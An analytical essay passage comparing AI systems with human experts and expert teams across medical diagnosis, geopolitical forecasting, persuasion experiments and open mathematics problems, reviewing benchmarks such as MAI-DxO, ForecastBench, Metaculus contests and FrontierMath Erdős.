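Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes. The most accurate setting runs several panels and combines their conclusions, which should reduce noise much as averaging the judgments of Goldberg's psychologists did.

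| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors, on average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Most accurate doctor | 41% | not given |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are estimates for visits and tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A model working without the panel investigated a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

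The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI systems were scored on all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the systems tended to do better on the newest cases. Memorisation probably doesn't explain it either, since most of those cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

The choice of human baseline may explain much of the result. Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. Each worked alone and spent an average of 12 minutes on a case. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and all other online medical information, because a search could have led them to the published case and its answer.

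This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the study compared what a generalist could remember with what a model had learned from a vast amount of text. A family doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and ask whether the model should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists.

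Nobody knows how such a team would have scored. Researchers could find out by giving a few specialists an offline medical library and several hours per case. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses for the 56 cases, or about 14 per case, so researchers could also get a rough idea by checking how often the most common diagnosis was right. Abreu showed with simulated experts that a vote can do far better than individuals who are right only 20% of the time, as long as their wrong answers are scattered. But a vote wouldn't help if most of the doctors never ordered the decisive test.

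The results of older studies also depended on which doctors took part. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* pooled 83 studies, in which GPT-4 was the model tested most often. The models did about as well as non-expert doctors but 15.8 percentage points worse than experts. Those models are now obsolete and most of the studies had a high risk of bias, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they suggest that comparing models with specialists instead of generalists can change the result a great deal.

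### From written cases to patients

Clinicians have usually tidied up a written case before anyone tries to solve it, so Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1 on the unedited records of 76 patients at an emergency department in Boston. At three stages of each patient's visit, o1 and two experienced doctors gave diagnoses from the same text. Two other doctors graded the answers and could almost never tell which came from a machine. The table shows how often each was exactly right or very close.

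| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 correctly diagnosed 51 of them, nine more than the better doctor. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two patients, so its advantage was greatest when there was little information to work with.

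The experiment compared o1 with only two doctors, and they had only the records, while a doctor in the department can see how ill a patient looks. Emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient before they know the diagnosis. No group of doctors used o1, so the experiment shows that the model could give a good second opinion but not what doctors would do with it.

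Google's AMIE, a medical system based on a language model, has taken histories from real patients by text chat. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of primary care doctors, although AMIE couldn't see the patients' records. This was an early study of feasibility and safety, and larger comparisons are still needed.

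A trial in Kenya also measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. About half used AI Consult, a program in which GPT-4o checked their notes during the consultation and warned them of possible mistakes. They were free to ignore its warnings.

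Among 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the difference could have been due to chance. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more. With so few failures, even a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

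Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from the clinic company and OpenAI, had earlier reported similar improvements in a 39,849-visit study that didn't assign officers at random. Reviewers in both studies relied on the officers' notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

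The officers seem to have overruled the tool too often. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it completely in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified only 28% of the time. However, the officers saw the patients in person and may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes.

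But a model can also help by prompting someone to collect new information, which the overruling formula leaves out. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which the tool was checking the work of Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. She heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart, which the program had no way to listen for, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that on any other day she would have missed the problem and "that child would have just gone home."

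### A higher score or a new ability?

The doctors in these studies often scored lower than a model, but other doctors had already diagnosed the cases. The journal cases that Microsoft used have official answers because a hospital team eventually worked out what was wrong, perhaps after weeks of tests. A system that solves 85.5% of them is much better than a generalist working alone for 12 minutes, but a collection of solved cases can't show whether the system can diagnose anything that a good hospital could not. The collection also included no healthy patients, so the study couldn't measure how often the system finds diseases that aren't there.

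Other medical AI comes closer to a new ability. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina. It learned to tell men's eyes from women's with high accuracy, something eye specialists had no known way of doing. Doctors already know their patients' sex, but the result showed that the images contained information specialists had missed. The network learned from recorded facts about the patients rather than from specialists' opinions, so, as with AlphaFold, it isn't an example of imitation outperforming experts.

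The best argument that language models make a new activity possible is their low price. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in richer countries, so a clinic there could hardly pay a senior doctor to review every consultation before the patient goes home. In the Kenyan trial, running the model cost about four cents per patient. A senior doctor could have done the same checking, probably well, but most of these clinics would have had no one available.

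## Forecasting and persuasion: a prediction about human teams

Doctors who used GPT-4 often did worse than GPT-4 alone. But in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two other tasks, "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They thought this particularly true of teams, especially teams with simple automated tools.

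Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same reason for both predictions, the high "irreducible error" in these fields. Chance affects elections so much, for example, that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. They think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone could do.

They admitted that the predictions were not precise. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion or poor calibration in forecasting. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.)

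### What a perfect forecaster would score

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a probability forecast with the Brier score,

$$(p-o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June. She scores 0.04 if it falls and 0.64 if it survives, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

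The score also makes the idea of irreducible error more exact. If the event really has probability $q$, a forecast of $p$ will on average score

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

Only the first part depends on the forecaster. If $q$ is 0.7, a perfect forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 80% scores 0.22, so the second forecaster has little room to improve.

But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of these 70% events really have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart will average 0.17. People may therefore be close to the limit for the evidence they have time to read, while a system that reads much more has a lower limit.

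### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually tests programs' forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, so the programs can't have memorised the answers. It compares the programs with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

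In late 2025, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of language models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd, from second a year earlier, when it was ahead of every model. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

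By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model weighs their reasoning before the system gives a final probability.

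"Parity" means that the institute could not detect a difference. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill or a small human lead. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by the AI company Lightning Rod.

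The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI forecasts with the median of many superforecasters' answers. One reader of its earlier results objected that this was unfair to the AI, because it compared a single model with a crowd whose individual errors partly cancel out. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions, and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of current systems. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes this as a frozen baseline. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But the old forecasts have one advantage as a team baseline, because nobody who made them could have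 consulted the 2026 systems.

The type of question also matters. About half of the leaderboard's results come from dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes.

The rest are market questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and which are more often about one-off political events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that in April 2026, superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on an index where higher is better. By July, Cassi's system had narrowly passed them, and 17 systems were ahead of them on a preliminary ranking that covers only dataset questions.

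On market questions, however, entrants receive the current market price, which combines the forecasts of everyone trading. Cassi's best result on political questions therefore had human forecasts as an input, and it can't show how well the system would do without them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) counted 442 forecasters who did worse than the price they were given and none who reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating it.

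### Contests between people and programs

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, lets people and programs answer the same questions over the same period, so the human baseline is not out of date. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

The winning program beat individual people, not a team. Luck also has a lot to do with who comes first in a field of hundreds, even if the entrants near the top are about equally good. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies in the contest, describes such placings as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the people in the Cup were probably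 experts working with computers. If the program drew on other entrants' forecasts, which is unclear, those entrants deserve part of the credit.

Metaculus also runs a comparison much closer to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. It compares the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best programs. Wilson (2026) reports the programs' score against the professionals for each season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

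| Season | Programs' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, though four of them individually beat every program. Adding more programs didn't help. All 274 together scored −12.08, which suggests that the weaker ones added more error than averaging could remove.

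Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. The table makes this look plausible, but the change between spring and summer was too small to count as further progress.

### Have the best people reached the limit?

If people already forecast about as well as possible, AI should level off at about their standard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass them. The blog's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* begins with the opposing case from Daniel Reeves, whose 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Reeves thinks those models may already be close to the best possible.

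Alexander replies that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues try to make teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier scores were about 0.04 better than the score from guessing 50% every time. Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, score about 0.13 better than guessing 50%.

He then roughly estimates how much better forecasting could get, on a scale where professionals score about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. One method assumes that AI will surpass the best human team by as much as that team surpasses ordinary superforecasters, and another uses the gap between people and programs in chess. His three estimates of the ceiling are 56, 65 and 85. If a market gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, forecasters at those levels would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander makes clear that these are guesses by analogy,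 but they show that an AI could be well ahead of people and still be wrong about many elections.

His figures also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction. He puts the world's best forecasting team at 40 to 50, so professionals at 35 are not at the limit. But that team consists of people with good tools, so its success is not evidence against the prediction.

The evidence so far supports the forecasting prediction. In the best test, which compares trained people with the best programs, the programs had not pulled ahead as of December 2026. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, described the forecasting and persuasion predictions as already falsified or soon to be. The forecasting prediction has not been falsified yet, but it may be soon, given how far the programs caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

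### What forecasting systems learn from results

The language models in these systems learned mostly from human writing, but their developers can also use feedback from actual outcomes. According to Hindustan Times, developers can give a program only the information available before a past event, have it forecast the outcome, check the answer, change its instructions and try again. People can't practice the same way because they can't forget outcomes they already know, such as who won the last election.

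The danger is that the AI sees the answer, perhaps on a web page that someone updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concluded that claims of parity with superforecasters had not been tested rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or statistical noise. Live contests like Metaculus's don't have the problem of leaked answers.

So far the main gain is in price and speed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. *Telling the Future* estimates that a language model can do a week of its author's research in half an hour. For one question, the model's program read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents.

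Forecasts this cheap could allow new uses, such as comparing the likely effects of fifty versions of a policy before choosing one. That requires conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Researchers told Alexander that AI was still worse at these than top superforecasters, although the researchers were waiting for better measurements.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

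The main evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three experiments, British participants rated how far they agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes, and afterwards they rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

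All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows the change in agreement, in points, compared with the control group.

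| Persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

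A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

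### Better arguments or more of them?

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as much time as the debaters took before sending them.

The researchers also gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Coaching improved their results by about one point, which could be chance, and the unrestricted AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But the slowed-down AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

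So at equal speed and length, the AI argued about as well as coached champions, and its lead came from saying more. Limiting its speed and length cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of people and AIs in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. The limits changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

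Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most fields outside games like chess, but in these conversations it seems to have accounted for most of the difference.

The experiment also shows how a better-equipped human team might catch up. Each persuader worked alone, couldn't type while waiting for a reply, and couldn't paste in text. The researchers wanted to keep out AI-written text, but they also kept out paragraphs the persuaders could have prepared themselves. One person writing at the debaters' pace would need more than eight minutes for 294 words. Five or six people writing different parts of the reply, or one person with a good file of prepared paragraphs, could send that much in a minute or two. Nobody had such help, so the experiment establishes that AI can beat individual experts in text, but not that it can beat an expert-computer team.

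### Acting against one's own interest

Even a win over such a team would not settle the prediction about persuasion, which concerns getting people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their opinion in a survey. Donating costs them money, but people often give to charity willingly and are glad they did.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In an earlier test, an AI tried to persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people do this voluntarily, so the test revealed little about whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous. The same objection applies to a donation of up to £1, and they can't have invented it to save the prediction, because they made it before the new experiment.

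The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore does not test the persuasion prediction. A small, harmless experiment could test it more closely. Researchers could offer participants a choice between two payments and tell the persuaders to argue for the smaller one, making sure the difference doesn't go to anyone the participants might want to help. The human persuaders should work as a team with prepared material, and the researchers should explain the trick and pay everyone in full afterwards.

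Persuasion that isn't against anyone's interest can still matter a great deal, for instance in an election. In their newsletter post *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that generative AI gives people who spread disinformation "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". The experiments support the claim about cost but cast some doubt on the claim about capabilities, since the AI also did better per conversation than the professionals. The canvassers received £140 an hour, or about £23 for ten minutes of conversation, so talking to a million voters would cost a campaign about £23 million in wages alone. An AI could hold those conversations for far less, but the campaign would still have to find a million people willing to spend ten minutes reading its messages, which the participants in the experiments were paid to do.

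## Mathematics: from assistance to new proofs

The debaters and canvassers who lost to AI worked alone, so a better-equipped team might have matched it. That doubt is weaker when a system solves an open problem in mathematics. A problem is open if nobody has published a solution, so every mathematician who tried it has failed, whatever software they used and however many years they spent. A system that solves one has done something no team of experts with computers had managed. To meet Cunningham's super-strong grade, a system only has to match whichever expert comes closest, and on an open problem even that expert has no proof.

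But perhaps few experts had tried to solve these problems. Many of the first open problems that AI solved came from the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a post by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, many of these never attracted much attention and turned out to need only a modest effort. Solving an open problem is a strict test of AI only if capable people have seriously worked on it.

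### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made about one of his best-known problems. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. A longer distance does better. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 5, because going 3 across and 4 up covers the same distance as going 5 straight ahead. If we shrink the grid until 5 becomes 1, large grids have nearly $6n$ pairs. By choosing the best distance for each size of grid, Erdős got at least

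$$n^{1+c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a positive constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that this happens in every arrangement. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$, which leaves a wide gap.

OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many values of $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The exponent therefore doesn't approach 1, so the conjecture is false.

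We can treat each grid point as a complex number $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced the grid with richer number systems, in which every number has $f$ complex coordinates instead of one. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, which runs roughly as follows.

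1. Choose a system in which a number that has size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them.
2. Find at least $u^f$ numbers of this kind. They will serve as steps from one point to another.
3. Collect the numbers, with a suitable fixed denominator, whose coordinates all lie within a fixed range. There are at most $A^f$ of them, and enough of the steps lead from one number in the collection to another.
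4. Plot one coordinate of each number on the plane. Different numbers give different points, and each step is still one unit long.

If the collection has $N$ points, the number of pairs one unit apart is at least

$$\tfrac12\,(Au/c)^f\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,N^{\,1+\log(u/c)/\log A}.$$

This $c$ is a different constant, which accounts for steps that lead out of range and for how thinly the numbers are spread. With invented values of $A=1{,}000{,}000$ and $u/c=2$, the exponent is about 1.05 however large $f$ becomes, as long as $A$, $u$ and $c$ don't change.

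The difficulty is finding systems with more and more coordinates in which $u$ stays above $c$. Number theorists already had a method for building suitable systems, based on work that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964, but nobody had used it on this problem.

### Who did what

OpenAI's staff chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing the model. The company describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. The model produced the whole proof in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation.

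Nine outside mathematicians wrote the *Remarks*. One of them, Daniel Litt, had checked the proof at OpenAI's request and says it didn't take him long to be convinced. The group also improved the proof. The original relied on a delicate balance between many prime numbers, and Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that one prime was enough. The original also gave no value for $\delta$, while the simplified version gives about $6\times10^{-38}$, which Sawin later raised to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). The group also identified closely related earlier work that the model's paper had not properly cited.

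Other people later translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The original is 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version takes 1.2 million lines, mainly because it includes a full proof of a deep theorem that the paper cites.

### Could a team of experts have found it?

The objection that few experts had tried the problem seems weak here, since Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks that most of them were trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős always said it was true, and that far fewer had seriously looked for a counterexample.

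Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one, using number systems with a limited number of coordinates. He considered letting the number grow but found the idea "very scary", because such constructions are hard to control and often fail. According to Sawin, there was also little to encourage him. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to take more and more points from one number system, and this gives Erdős's old bound again whichever system you choose. That result gave no reason to expect that a sequence of larger systems would do better.

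Another member of the group, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes the nine of them would have found a counterexample if they had searched for one together for as long as they spent studying the model's proof. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. Wood made this estimate after seeing the answer, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. If Wood is right, the model combined the knowledge of several specialists and persisted with an unlikely idea, but it had no mathematical ability that a well-chosen team lacked.

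Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints, such as "look for a counterexample" or "use other number systems", that would let experts reconstruct it. He guesses that the list for the AI's proof is fairly short, and that the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would be much longer because they used several surprising ideas. Gowers would still have recommended the AI's proof without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. He also expects AI to solve many problems soon that we can't explain away with a short list of hints.

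### Epoch's 68 problems

We can't learn how often a system fails from a single success, so Bloom chose 68 conjectures for a test called FrontierMath Erdős. All were open in August 2026, and he considered them important and difficult. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had a library of mathematical papers but no internet access, and an answer counted only if it passed a check in Lean.

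GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different software around the model, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
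| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These prices, which look very low next to a mathematician's salary, exclude failed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The score may understate Astra's ability, since a correct argument received no credit if the model couldn't write it in Lean within the budget.

The results soon went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the problems, listed 17 as solved by 29 October. Many of the additional solutions came from a large collection of results that OpenAI published that month.

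### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. This is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that a blow-up can happen. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the institute's rules allow.

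International Business Times reports in *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, and that another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. But human experts were getting close too. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be solved next.

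OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the two released AI-assisted results on related equations. On 20 November they claimed a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released a data file others need to check it. If the result holds up, this team of experts working with computers was never far behind OpenAI's 10,000 agents and later overtook them.

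Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had used drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. OpenAI denied doing so and said an internal investigation had confirmed that his prompts could not have influenced its system.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If each family represents one solved problem, which is only roughly true, the model solved about 9% of the problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

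Litt points out that a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while AI has done best by working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A skilled team could probably have solved many of these problems, but nobody could have paid skilled teams to try all 4,000. On that evidence, systematically attempting thousands of research problems is a new activity, even if the individual proofs don't require a new ability.

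Other systems are built to work with mathematicians on their research, such as the AI co-mathematician that Google introduced in May 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said that mathematicians using its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window had solved five open problems. Such results show what mathematicians can do with AI, but not what the AI could have done without them.

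### What has survived checking

A Lean check is reliable because a small program called the kernel tests each step against basic rules of logic. But the check establishes only the exact statement in the code, so people still have to confirm that this statement is the theorem they care about.

*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match its written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but has not finished its review. The result is therefore probably correct, although the paper may describe a different proof from the one the computer checked.

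The 722 manuscripts are more mixed. OpenAI withdrew three the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The rest need human readers to check them, and nobody has yet published a review of the whole collection.

Later in October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. That is half of another Millennium problem. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists that OpenAI had convened accepted the proof after checking the statements in the Lean code, though they said they didn't fully understand the written version. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's techniques from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that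 a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s."

The most famous result came from about six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's model. On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that he directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude was well ahead of him by the end. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after checking them with several independent programs.

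No human had solved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, though many had almost certainly tried. But we can't tell how far Claude would have got without a specialist to direct it. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that solving the problem would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). That sounds more like a new connection, but we can't yet say whether the proof also contains a new kind of mathematics, and even Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of it.

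### Counting the attempts

The mathematics in these proofs came at least partly from human papers, which the models had learned to predict. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using what it learned by imitation.

Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If it succeeded in $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts, the usual estimate is

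$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Astra solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, so its pass@1 is 50%. There are six ways to pick two attempts out of four, and only one picks both failures, so its pass@2 is 5/6, or about 83%. (This treats the four attempts as alike, although Epoch varied the conditions.)

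The ranking of two models can depend on $k$. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance of solving the rest. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 60 of the 100 problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
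| 1 | 4% | 54% |
| 10 | 32% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model does far better than the untrained model when each gets one attempt per problem. But the untrained model overtakes it at 28 attempts, because after training the model finds some problems much easier and can no longer solve others.

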